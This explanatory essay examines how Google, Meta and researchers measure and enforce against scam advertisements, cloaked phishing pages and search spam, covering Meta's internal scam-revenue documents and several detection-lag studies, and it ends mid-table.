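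Google blocked 63% more advertisements in 2025 than in 2024 and issued 36% fewer suspensions. It credits its Gemini models, which assess an advertiser's intent instead of looking for keywords. Reviewing advertisements on submission also removes the delay during which a scam could run. Google says its teams also acted on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024.

The 80% fall in wrongful suspensions would be a large improvement for honest advertisers, but without the starting number, nobody outside Google can calculate how common they still are. The figure also covers only suspended accounts, not rejected advertisements. Search Engine Land reports that some British and American advertisers have recently received bulk disapproval notices although they could find no violation.

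A fall in user reports is better evidence than a high removal count, because reports come from people who saw what enforcement missed. In 2024, Google responded to a wave of advertisements in which AI-generated versions of public figures seemed to endorse scams. It changed its rules, assembled a team of more than 100 experts and permanently suspended over 700,000 accounts. Google says that user reports of these advertisements then fell by 90%. That figure could still overstate the success if the remaining fakes were the convincing ones, because people don't report scams they haven't noticed.

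### The missing denominator

Google's claim that it stopped over 99% of bad advertisements before anyone saw them counts only the advertisements it caught. Three hypothetical enforcers illustrate how much such a figure can leave out. Each publishes the share of its catches that it made before the advertisement ran.

| Enforcer | Caught before running | Caught after running | Never caught | Published figure | Share of bad advertisements that ran |
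|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 990 | 10 | 0 | 99% | 1% |
| B | 990 | 10 | 1,000 | 99% | 50.5% |
| C | 900 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 10% |

Enforcers A and B both publish a figure of 99%, although B lets half of all bad advertisements run. Enforcer C performs far better than B but publishes a lower figure. If user complaints led B to find 500 of the advertisements it had been missing, its published figure would drop to 66%, so an enforcer looks worse on this measure when it finds its own mistakes this way.

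Most of what Google blocks is not fraud. The 8.3 billion advertisements it caught include ones that broke rules on trademarks, gambling and the use of personal data for targeting. Google attributes 602 million of them to the violations most closely associated with scams. If 99% of the 8.3 billion never ran, as many as 83 million did, and Google does not report how many of those were scams. If all of them were, Google would have caught only about 86% of the 602 million before they ran.

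Measuring what an enforcer misses requires sampling the advertisements people saw, as Facebook does with posts. A random sample of 10,000 views can be enough. If 1% of the advertisements people see are scams, the sample will contain about 100 scams, and the estimate will usually fall between 0.8% and 1.2%. If only 0.1% are scams, the estimate will usually fall between 0.04% and 0.16%, which is rough but still far more informative than a count of removals.

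Leathern (2024) ran Facebook's work on advertising abuse until the end of 2020 and later worked at Google. In *The One Simple Trick to Measuring Abuse*, he writes that "we need to know the denominator" and argues that regulators should make platforms release a daily random sample of their advertisements for each country. Researchers and nonprofits could then label the samples by their own published methods and compare the platforms.

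No large platform appears to publish such a figure for advertisements, and Google and Meta give only counts. The platforms probably have the figure, though. Google was sampling running advertisements in 2011, and according to Gurley and Allen, teams at larger platforms regularly review random samples of what users see. Google also publishes one statistic based on views. According to its *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*, 98% of the advertisements people saw in Australia in 2025 came from advertisers whose identity Google had verified. Verified advertisers can still run scams, but a company that can calculate this percentage can also count views of other kinds of advertisement.

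Public archives of advertisements are a partial substitute. Transparency rules in the European Union and Britain allowed Gen Digital, a security company, to collect 14.57 million advertisements in 23 days. Gurley and Allen's interviewees still wanted archives to offer random samples weighted by views or spending, because researchers can often search only for particular advertisers.

Someone other than the enforcer should do the labelling, as the email industry shows. Unlike advertising platforms, Microsoft (2026) publishes how many serious threats its filter misses per 1,000 users, and it finds that it misses fewer than any competitor it tested. But Microsoft decided what counted as a threat. Proofpoint, which sells a rival filter, used its own definition to calculate that Microsoft's filter misses 408 advanced threats a year for every 1,000 users.

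A platform that published its scam rate would be tempted to lower it by narrowing its definition of a scam. Gurley and Allen report a proposal to address this by giving regulators, auditors and researchers the full history of the platform's rules and its instructions to reviewers. Because of cloaking, the sample would also have to include the page that the user received, or labellers would need disguises as good as those in PhishParrot.

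### Making users look like inspectors

Cloakers lose little by turning away anyone who might be an inspector. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a Chrome extension, Spartacus, that uses this caution to protect people. The extension adds a word such as "bot" to the name the browser sends when it requests a page, and withholds the address of the page the user came from. A cloaked phishing site then treats the user as a security crawler and sends an error message or redirects the user to a harmless site, so Spartacus can protect users without having to identify the site as malicious.

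Making a visitor's browser look like an inspector's can hide phishing pages from that visitor, because most phishers use crude checks. Zhang and colleagues examined 2,933 phishing kits and found that 96.5% tried to recognise inspectors from the details of their requests. Many kits simply looked for forbidden words in the browser's name. Adding "bot" to the name hid the phishing page on 720 of 725 cloaked phishing sites.

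In the main test, Spartacus visited 160,728 reported phishing addresses between November 2020 and July 2021, and 82.3% of them showed it nothing malicious. The researchers also tested existing defences by submitting 45,526 addresses to both Google Safe Browsing and VirusTotal and allowing five days for a detection.

| Outcome | Addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only Spartacus avoided the phishing page | 24,154 | 53.1% |
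| Spartacus avoided it and the existing services detected it | 16,698 | 36.7% |
| Only the existing services detected it | 4,598 | 10.1% |
| Neither | 76 | 0.2% |

The existing services detected 47% of the addresses and Spartacus avoided about 90%. If the two had failed independently, roughly 5% would have got past both, but only 76 addresses did, and the researchers inspected these and found no phishing sites. Crawlers easily detect a site that does not cloak, and cloaking makes the site hide from Spartacus. Layered defences work best in cases like this, where evading one makes a scammer more vulnerable to the other.

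Some of the success may be due to the choice of sites. All the addresses came from a feed of reported phishing sites, so the test left out sites hidden well enough to escape notice. Spartacus also protects people only as long as phishers look for the clues it imitates.

The effect on honest websites was small at the time. Of 629,843 popular websites, 0.48% blocked Spartacus or showed it a different layout. That figure may be out of date, since Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that about a fifth of popular websites refused a visitor identified as ChatGPT-User. Spartacus probably causes fewer refusals because it keeps the browser's real name and only adds a word to it. But websites have become much more likely to block automated visitors since 2021.

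Phishers could respond by turning away only visitors that exactly match a known crawler. They would then reach users of the Spartacus extension again, but security companies could load the pages by slightly changing their crawlers' names. Phishers could also make every visitor solve a puzzle before seeing the page. Spartacus can't counter that, though Zhang and colleagues expect the extra effort would put off some victims. Phishers have little reason to do either until many people use Spartacus.

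## The case that the enforcer's incentives set the level of abuse

Both arguments so far assume that an enforcer acts against the abuse it finds. People who put incentives first doubt this. The strongest version of their claim is that the enforcer has already flagged much of the abuse on its platform, knows roughly how much money that abuse brings in, and leaves it running because removing it would cost more. A better classifier would then change little, since the enforcer would still choose which warnings to act on.

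The main evidence comes from internal Meta documents that Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters described in November and December 2025. Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams wrote them over about four years. The Pulitzer Prizes honoured the reporting and have republished the articles. The table lists the central claims and the replies of Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman.

| Internal documents | Meta's reply |
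|---|---|
| Meta projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate advertisements |
| Meta showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day | User reports of scam advertisements fell by 58% in 18 months |
| Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged likely scammers below that level more | The higher prices made suspicious advertisers less competitive in auctions |
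| In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
| A small advertiser needed at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some big spenders passed 500 strikes and stayed | No specific reply, but Stone said the documents as a whole "present a selective view" |
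| Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulation was imminent | That is not company policy |

### Money from scams and limits on enforcement

The argument doesn't depend on the disputed 10.1%. Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, told a London conference that this estimate included suspicious but unproven advertisements, and some from honest businesses that scammers had apparently copied. She said "real scams" might have brought in 3% to 4% of revenue in 2024, or $4.9 billion to $6.6 billion, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads 'might' have accounted for* (2026). That is close to Meta's own narrower estimate, in a separate internal document, of $7 billion in annual revenue from "higher risk" scam advertisements.

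The fall in user reports may well reflect real progress, but it is harder to weigh because Meta had given people little reason to report anything. In 2023 its safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. Those reports concerned messages rather than advertisements, but someone who gets no response to a report about a message may not bother to report an advertisement.

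Meta had about $90 billion of revenue in the first half of 2025, so the 0.15% limit came to $135 million. According to a document from November 2024, Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that posed a "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure. Within the limit, the team could have removed less than 4% of that revenue, and even less if it mistakenly blocked honest advertisers, because revenue lost that way also counted towards the limit. Stone may be right that the limit was not absolute, but the manager in charge cited it when telling staff to be cautious.

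Meta did plan to give up some revenue to reduce the abuse. After executives presented a plan to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, in October 2024, they aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Based on 2024 revenue, the full reduction would cost Meta about $7 billion a year. The schedule seems to have depended on finances as much as on detection. Staff worried that a sudden drop in revenue would upset business projections, and Meta planned to concentrate on countries where regulators were likely to act soon.

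Some accounts stayed live even though Meta's staff knew about them. In 2025 an employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints. Reuters checked five accounts named in one of these reports and found two still live more than six months later. Meta removed both after Reuters asked about them.

An enforcer can also tolerate abuse by writing narrow rules. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff judged that only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest, including advertisements for fake concert tickets and fake jobs at technology companies, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A classifier that enforced those rules perfectly would have missed more than three-quarters of the scams the police reported.

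### Penalty bids

Meta sells advertising space by auction. Before the bidding, its systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. Since 2024, advertisers who look suspicious but fall short of the threshold for a ban have had to pay more to win, which Meta calls a "penalty bid".

Suppose an honest shop bids $10 to show its advertisement a thousand times, and Meta requires a suspected scammer to bid 50% more, or $15. A scammer who earns $12 from a thousand showings would lose money and drops out, but one who earns $40 can pay the $15 and still profit. The penalty therefore removes the less profitable scams and leaves those that take the most from their victims, while Meta earns more from each one that remains.

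A consumer lawsuit described in KTVU's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users* objects that "the riskier the advertiser, the more money Meta makes". That may be true of a scammer who keeps buying ads, but apparently not overall, since Stone said that in the months after Meta introduced the policy, tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

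Penalty bids serve a reasonable purpose when an enforcer suspects an advertiser but can't be sure, because overpaying for a while hurts an honest advertiser less than losing its account. The policy is much harder to defend where Meta had better evidence. Meta found that more than half the advertisements from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices, and it responded by charging the company more. Meta says it later cut ties.

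### Protected accounts and the delay for human review

Beijing Tengze belonged to a part of Meta's business where the company knew abuse was common. China's government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta's revenue from China reached $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta sells most of this advertising through 11 large agencies. These recruit smaller agencies that deal with the advertisers, so Meta often doesn't know who its customer is.

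Meta gives the large agencies' accounts a protection it calls "mistake prevention". Its systems often shut down a flagged advertisement from an ordinary account immediately, but one from a protected account keeps running until a person has reviewed it, which may take days or never happen. According to one internal document, the extra time was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives". Horwitz's test advertisements, which promised implausible returns, ran through such accounts without interruption.

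Cloaking does not cause this delay, because the classifier has already flagged the advertisement. Meta chose to risk showing a scam for a few days rather than risk interrupting an honest exporter. That could be sensible if most flagged advertisements from these accounts were innocent. But when staff examined 800 Chinese accounts in May 2025, they found $28 million spent on advertisements that had broken the rules in the previous month, and more than 75% of that spending came from protected accounts.

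One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, and a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only a small group of accounts, which were responsible for $2.8 million a month. Stone said that these numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

### The crackdown on advertisers in China

In 2024 Meta calculated that about 19% of its revenue from China came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a dedicated team, which cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Late in 2024, after what one document calls an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause and then disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

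Meta disputes the implied motive. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered it disbanded but had told staff to "redouble efforts" against scams everywhere, including in China. In February 2025, however, managers dropped the goal of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world and decided only to keep China's share of global harm from growing. Stone later said this was part of a shift of resources to the most serious harms worldwide.

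Meta halved the share in six months, against the same adversaries, once it gave a team the job. This is strong evidence that technical limits had not kept the share at 19%. Leathern, the former Facebook executive, drew a similar conclusion. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) quotes him as saying that "there are ways to make it lower". He suggested measuring each agency's violation rate and dropping the worst agencies.

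The rise is weaker evidence about what happens when an enforcer relaxes. Meta kept no control group, meaning a comparable set of advertisers that it left alone, so other changes may explain part of either movement. Four seem worth considering:

- **Honest spending.** The figures are shares of revenue, so they also move when honest companies spend more or less. In July 2024 the retailers Shein and Temu, which were not a source of the fraud, were spending $17 million a day between them, about a third of Meta's revenue from China. If both had halved their spending in 2025 and nothing else had changed, the banned share would have risen from 9% to about 11%, which is well short of 16%.
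- **New agencies.** Meta lifted a freeze on approving new Chinese agencies at about the time it wound up the team. Half of the $240 million a year that the new agencies brought in broke the rules. That is less than 1% of Meta's revenue from China, so these agencies explain little of the rise unless they grew quickly.
- **Adaptation.** Scammers may have learned to get round the team's methods by 2025, in which case the share would have risen even if the team had stayed.
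- **Displacement.** Some scammers may have moved to accounts outside China during the crackdown. The fall from 19% to 9% would then overstate the benefit to users.

Meta could have settled much of this with a randomised test, by applying the stricter checks to half of the agencies and comparing them with the rest. It had apparently tested other measures, since according to one document it shelved several that had looked effective in internal tests.

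The crackdown was also expensive. Ten percentage points of Meta's revenue from China is about $1.8 billion a year, or 1.1% of the company's total revenue in 2024. That is seven times the 0.15% limit on lost revenue that Meta set for its vetting team a few months later. The actual loss would have been smaller, because another advertiser usually buys a banned advertiser's space.

### Advertiser verification in Taiwan and elsewhere

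Meta often doesn't know who its advertisers are, a problem that verification addresses. In 2025, a person could buy most ads on its platforms using only an account with an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth. Meta estimated that it could verify all advertisers in any country within six weeks. Doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue lost by blocking unverified advertisers. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Google began verifying advertisers in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them.

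Taiwan made it more expensive for Meta to delay verifying advertisers. It passed a law in 2023 requiring platforms to verify financial advertisers, and extended the requirement to all advertisers after Meta failed to satisfy its regulators. Meta's staff wrote that the fine would be $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement, and calculated that the total would exceed everything the company earned in Taiwan. Meta then hurried to comply before the deadline. In 2025 Taiwan fined it only about $590,000, for four violations, so Meta evidently complied mainly because of the threat of larger fines.

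Reuters reported that in Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements in Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reported that investment scams fell by 96% and impersonation scams by 94% over a year. The two sets of figures are compatible because the ministry counted the kinds of scam it had targeted most heavily, and it had also built a system to scan Meta's advertisements and a website where the public could report them. Meta's figure is therefore the better guide to the effect of verification alone. It also implies that at least 71% of the scam advertisements remained.

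Much of the reduction was displacement to other countries. An advertiser on Meta can target several countries at once. If a scammer budgets $900 to reach people in Taiwan, Japan and Australia, and Meta blocks the advertisement in Taiwan, the scammer can still spend the whole $900 in the other two countries. Meta's staff found this pattern after the change in Taiwan and wrote that the revenue had moved to "the remaining target countries" and that "this would go for harm as well".

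Meta's delivery system moved the scam advertisements to other countries without any action by the scammers. Meta could have prevented this by suspending an advertisement everywhere once the advertiser failed verification in one country. Some honest advertisers would have lost sales, because a small business may skip verification if it decides that Taiwan isn't worth the paperwork. But that cost of stricter enforcement doesn't make displacement inevitable.

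In Japan, Meta avoided mandatory verification. Regulators there judged the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads it runs. Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people used to find scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what they found. They wanted scam ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". By the end, they had gone four days without finding any.

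Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta also removes the advertisements from its platforms. That is an important difference from cloaking, in which the scam stays up. But once an enforcer knows which searches its regulator will run and cleans up those results first, the results no longer show how common scams are elsewhere on the platform. The random samples that Leathern wants platforms to release would avoid this problem.

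Meta has since begun to verify more advertisers. PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis* reports that in 2025 Meta extended its verification requirement to securities advertisements in India and to campaigns in Thailand, but published no figures on the effect. Meta (2026) announced that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March and 55% in 2024. The rest would come from low-risk businesses "like your local ice cream shop".

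Meta's 90% target is a share of revenue, not of advertisers. Sezen Yeşil, Meta's public policy director for Turkey and Azerbaijan, said in November 2026 that Meta had verified half of its advertisers, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). Because large companies account for much of the spending, Meta could reach 90% of revenue and still leave a great many small advertisers unchecked. The remaining 10% would be large enough to include all the "real scams" in Amin's estimate. The plan will therefore work only if Meta can tell which small advertisers are low-risk.

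### The European Commission's finding

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on the duties of online platforms. Its investigation found that millions of scam advertisements were viewed billions of times in the Union (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, European Commission, 2026). The Commission considers that Meta failed to assess the risk properly, including that from AI-generated endorsements by public figures. It also faults Meta's measures against fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, and its tools for reporting them. The risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments.

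The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind its advertisements, for example through verification, and to make it easy for users to report suspected scams in large numbers. It also wants Meta to give reviewers better training and resources, exchange warning signs earlier with banks and other trusted organisations, and detect scams effectively both before and after an advertisement runs. Most of these measures are organisational, and none would require Meta to invent a classifier that adversaries cannot evade.

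Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The company said it fights scams because they hurt the people and businesses that use its services, and cited its removals, including 16 million scam-related accounts. Meta can still reply to the Commission in writing before any final decision.

If the Commission confirms a breach, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta's revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum would be more than $12 billion. In the internal documents, Meta had expected penalties of up to $1 billion, far less than it earned from the advertisements. A fine near the maximum would exceed those earnings, but the Commission took more than two and a half years after opening proceedings to reach a preliminary finding.

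American courts may also change Meta's incentives. Rhode Island sued Meta in October 2026 over its alleged tolerance of scam advertising (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). Santa Clara County in California alleges that Meta blocked anti-scam measures that cost too much (The Next Web, *Santa Clara County sues Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*). These allegations closely follow the Reuters articles, so they add little independent evidence.

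A ruling in another case may matter more. Section 230, an American law, protects platforms from most liability for what other people post. In March 2026 a federal judge let investors in a penny-stock scheme pursue Meta despite that protection, because they had sufficiently alleged that the scammers used Meta's generative AI tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026). If platforms had to compensate victims, each scam they missed would cost them money. Meta once calculated that such liability in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion.

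### Problems that a willing enforcer would still have

The opposing reply is that an enforcer with better incentives still would not know which advertisers are honest, so it would still ban some honest ones by mistake. In Amin's explanation of the 10.1% estimate, scammers copy real businesses, so a search wide enough to find most of the scams also picks up the businesses they copied.

Bans also do little if the advertiser can return. In May 2025, Meta's staff discussed closing the worst of the Chinese accounts. They expected the advertisers to move to accounts that were still open, and concluded that "it's likely the revenue will return". Meta made returning easier by checking so few identities, but verification would not stop it. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business, found that fraudsters used fake and stolen accounts and used AI to forge documents in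 case Meta asked for them. Stone calls verification "not a silver bullet", and Meta's results in Taiwan and Singapore support him.

Competitors' record suggests that Meta's weak incentives explain much, though not all, of the abuse on its platforms. In April 2025 Meta's staff reviewed online communities where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. Propellerfish also found TikTok stricter than Meta. Google and TikTok face cloaking, false documents and returning accounts too. Differences between the platforms' products and users could account for some of the gap, and Meta's staff gave no reasons for their conclusion.

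Even after the work of the team in China, 9% of revenue still came from banned advertisements. The team had only six months, so a longer effort might have lowered that share much further.

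## How long abuse runs before it is removed

How short a detection lag needs to be depends on how quickly victims arrive and how quickly the adversary replaces what the enforcer removes. Suppose a scam reaches half of its remaining victims each hour. After four hours it has reached 94% of all its victims. Cutting the lag from 24 hours to four would therefore protect only about 6% of them, while cutting it further to one hour would protect another 44%.

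Replacement sets a different limit. If each page stays up for a time L, and the adversary then needs a time R to put up the next one, the scam is live for this share of the time:

L / (L + R)

| Lifetime of a page (L) | Time to replace it (R) | Live share | Pages used per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 96% | 1 |
| 6 hours | 1 hour | 86% | 3.4 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% | 12 |
| 10 minutes | 1 hour | 14% | 21 |
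| 24 hours | 24 hours | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1 hour | 24 hours | 4% | 1 |

If an adversary takes one hour to replace a removed page, cutting the removal time from 24 hours to one hour only reduces the share of time a page is live from 96% to 50%. To get that share below 10%, the enforcer would have to remove each page within about seven minutes. An adversary who prepares the next page in advance has a replacement time of zero and always has a page live, however quickly pages are removed. Faster removal still makes that adversary use more pages, but this hurts only if pages are expensive.

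Most adversaries run many pages at once. The number live on a given day is the number of new pages per day multiplied by their average lifetime. If a spammer adds 100 pages a day and each lasts ten days, 1,000 are live. Halving the lifetime cuts that to 500, but the number returns to 1,000 if the spammer starts adding 200 a day.

### Cloaked search results in 2011

Wang and colleagues measured how long cloaked pages lasted with a crawler called Dagger, which they ran on Google, Yahoo and Bing from March to August 2011. Every four hours it searched for terms trending on Google, Twitter and Alexa, which tracked web traffic. Once a day it searched for 230 phrases about drugs. It collected the top hundred results each time, over 47 million in all, and opened the pages both as a user and as Google's crawler. It then repeated the searches for a week, or a month for the drug phrases, to see which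 cloaked pages were still there. Bing had too few cloaked results to be worth following.

Nearly 40% of the cloaked results for trending terms left Google's top hundred within a day, and another 25% left over the next six days. Among all results, the figures for the same periods were 20% and 15%. Cloaked results about drugs left more slowly. After two days, Google had lost 45% of its cloaked trending results but only 30% of its cloaked drug results. For Yahoo, the figures were 25% and 10%.

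A page may leave the top hundred without being caught, either because newer pages about the same celebrity overtake it or because the trick that raised its ranking stops working. Comparing cloaked pages with all results roughly corrects for this. At the rate for all results, 80 of every 100 cloaked pages would have remained after a day, but only 60 did. Something specific to cloaked pages therefore removed about a quarter of those that would otherwise have remained after a day and, by the same calculation, nearly half after a week. Even these estimates may overstate Google's enforcement, because spammers' ranking tricks tend to be short-lived.

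The pages kept cloaking for much longer than they kept their search rankings, and over 80% were still doing so after seven days. Many belonged to legitimate websites that spammers had hacked. The owners were unlikely to notice because they saw the spam only if they reached their own page through a search result.

Dagger followed individual pages, so the lifetimes it measured don't show whether new cloaked pages replaced the ones that disappeared. The overall prevalence suggests that many were replaced. A large share of cloaked pages disappeared every day in April 2011, yet they still made up about 1.2% of Google's trending results that month, slightly more than in March.

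### Faster clean-up and more hacked websites

Data covering a longer period can show whether removing abuse faster reduces it. *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) tracked Google's results for drug searches from April 2010 to September 2013. Criminals hacked websites that already ranked well, including university sites, and redirected visitors arriving from search engines to unlicensed pharmacies. The researchers counted an infection as over when the website stopped redirecting or dropped out of the results, so the measured lifetimes reflect both website owners' repairs and Google's changes to its results.

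The median lifetime of an infection fell from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 in 2013, though it varied widely from month to month. But the number of infected websites rose from about one per hundred search results to nearly four per hundred in late 2012. Each infected website could appear in many searches, so the share of results that redirected was far higher, rising from about 30% to nearly 60%.

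If infections lasted half as long and twice as many results redirected, the arithmetic above implies that criminals were infecting websites about four times as fast. Leontiadis and colleagues counted an increase close to that, and concluded that the attackers had adapted by "simply compromising more websites".

The match is only rough, partly because the median doesn't show how long the longest infections last. Of the 26,673 infections in the study, a third lasted five days or less, but 8% lasted more than a year and 459 lasted at least two years. An enforcer could lower the median by cleaning up the easy cases sooner and still leave most of the long-lived infections, which make up a large part of what users encounter on any given day.

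Google also tried to make the attack less effective by changing its ranking method in February 2011 to demote low-quality pages. The share of results that redirected fell slightly, but by May it was rising steeply again. A lasting decline began only in early 2013, after Firefox, Safari and Chrome had started to encrypt Google searches by default, which hid the search words from websites. Leontiadis and colleagues consider the encryption a plausible cause but could not prove it. They also found signs that some criminals had switched to redirects their crawler missed, but not enough of these redirects to cancel out the decline.

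Enforcers had put the least pressure on traffic brokers, the part of the business that would have been hardest to replace. Brokers are intermediate servers through which many hacked websites sent their visitors, and only seven hosting networks carried more than ten of them a day. Among sites seen for at least two days, the median hacked website lasted 34 days and the median broker 86. One American provider apparently stopped hosting brokers in 2013, and some of them moved to a Dutch network, so the researchers recommended that the networks act together.

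### Pages removed while accounts stay open

*Characterizing Long-tail SEO Spam on Cloud Web Hosting Services* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2016) studied doorway pages, which are stuffed with search phrases and pass visitors on to a seller. The study found 318,470 of them in 3,186 directories on ten services, including Amazon S3 and Google Drive, and revisited the live ones every three days. The pages lasted about seven weeks on average, and the directories lasted about twenty weeks.

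Liao and colleagues contrast the seven weeks with earlier research that found about one week for hacked websites. The real difference may be smaller, because the median infection in the drug-search study lasted 19 days.

The gap between pages and directories is more informative. A hosting service that deletes a page but leaves the directory open has reduced L without increasing R, because the spammer only has to upload another file. When Liao and colleagues repeated their searches from October 2014 to October 2015, new doorway pages appeared faster than the services deleted old ones, and 23% of the new pages were in directories already known to be abusive. They estimate that one spammer with 384 pages on Google Drive earned a modest $396 in October 2014 and $665 in January 2015, but basic hosting there was free.

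Some adversaries had to replace very little. In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker describe infiltrating a botnet, a network of hacked websites under common control, that manipulated search results. Unlike the botnets that send email spam, it was modest in size and its membership changed slowly. The researchers took this as a sign that its operators faced little pressure from enforcers.

### Phishing campaigns from the first victim to detection

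Search spam collects visitors for as long as it ranks well, whereas phishing emails go out in bursts, so most victims arrive soon after the page goes up. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured this timing in *Sunrise to Sunset*, using data from a large financial company that phishers often impersonated. Many phishing pages load pictures or code from the real company's website, or send victims there afterwards. The company's logs therefore recorded visits to these pages, and it could recognise many of the visitors as its customers.

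The data cover 404,628 phishing addresses from October 2018 to September 2019. Oest and colleagues counted a page as detected when its address appeared on the company's own list of phishing sites or on one shared across the industry. For victims whose accounts criminals later misused, the average attack went as follows.

| Time relative to detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 hours 42 minutes before | First visit by a non-victim, probably the phisher testing the page |
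| 8 hours 44 minutes before | First victim arrives |
| 0 | Page appears on a list of phishing sites |
| About 7 hours after | Browser warnings reach their full effect |
| 12 hours 26 minutes after | Last victim arrives |

Between 62% and 63% of the victims arrived before detection. (The paper gives 62.73% before and 37.73% after, which add up to slightly more than 100%.) The period before detection was only 41% of the attack's 21 hours, so victims arrived more than twice as fast before detection as after it, at about 7% of the total per hour compared with 3%. Arrivals slowed partly because people had worked through their inboxes, and probably also because of spam filters and browser warnings.

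Oest and colleagues compared victims who used browsers with built-in protection with victims overall. They estimated that phishing in protected browsers was 72% as successful one hour after detection as it had been before, 44% as successful after two hours, and less than 10% as successful from the seventh hour on. This is good evidence that browser warnings work once they appear, but because phishing kept succeeding for hours after detection, the detection lag understates how long people went unprotected.

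User reports came too late to protect most people from a 21-hour phishing campaign. On average, the first victim to report the email to the company did so 9.6 hours after the campaign began.

The average attack is also unrepresentative, because the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims. One campaign on a single hacked domain ran for 259 days, and another drew nearly 50,000 visits from the company's customers in one day. When the researchers reported some of the largest attacks, the phishers had moved to a new address on the same server by the time the old one was on the blocklists, so removing one address at a time had little effect.

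An enforcer can still act after a victim has visited a phishing page. At least 7.4% of the company's customers who visited one suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average about five days later. The company used the researchers' data to secure tens of thousands of accounts, and then adopted the system permanently. Because it could still lock accounts, missing the first nine hours was less serious for the company than for a browser maker, which could only warn people away from the page.

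These figures cover only phishing pages that left traces in one company's logs, about 39% of the pages known to have targeted it. Oest and colleagues also excluded visits more than a week before or after an address appeared on a list, which shortens the averages. The campaigns are now seven or eight years old.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies don't show a clear improvement, though few of them measure from the first victim. Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, examined 690,502 phishing domains from July 2021 to October 2024. For domains that phishers had registered themselves, the median time from registration to an entry on a blocklist was 16.3 days. For hacked domains it was 86 days, but that figure is a poor measure of how long the abuse ran, because the owner may have registered the domain years before it was hacked.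 Even 16.3 days is probably too high, since a phisher may leave a domain unused for a while after buying it.

Detection times varied widely between impersonated brands. Blocklists took a median of 1.4 days to catch domains imitating the US Postal Service and 440 days to catch those imitating Microsoft. Part of the gap is probably due to the same problem with how detection time is measured, since nearly half of the domains used against Microsoft were hacked, whereas phishers had registered 90% of those used against the Postal Service. Lim and colleagues suggest that closer monitoring or simpler scams may also explain the fast detections.

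Phishing domains stayed registered for an average of 11.5 days after detection, and for 23 days if their names closely resembled a brand's. Anyone whose browser didn't use the blocklist could still have reached them.

*PhishLumos* (2025) gives an indication of the lag for cloaked phishing. Its system starts from one phishing address and writes rules to find the rest of the campaign. It identified campaigns a median of 192.8 hours (about eight days) before experts at JPCERT/CC, Japan's centre for responding to computer security incidents, verified the addresses. Victims may not have been at risk for all eight days, because a rule can match an address that phishers have not used yet.

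The newest figures cover a wider range of scams. In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) built a system of two small AI models that explores a suspicious website, fills in its forms with invented details and checks its claims against other sources on the web. From 1 to 28 October 2026 they ran it on websites that had just obtained a security certificate. They confirmed 4,042 scam sites by hand, reported each to four protection services and to the companies hosting it, and tracked what happened over the next week.

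| | When ReDence found the site | Within a week |
|---|---|---|
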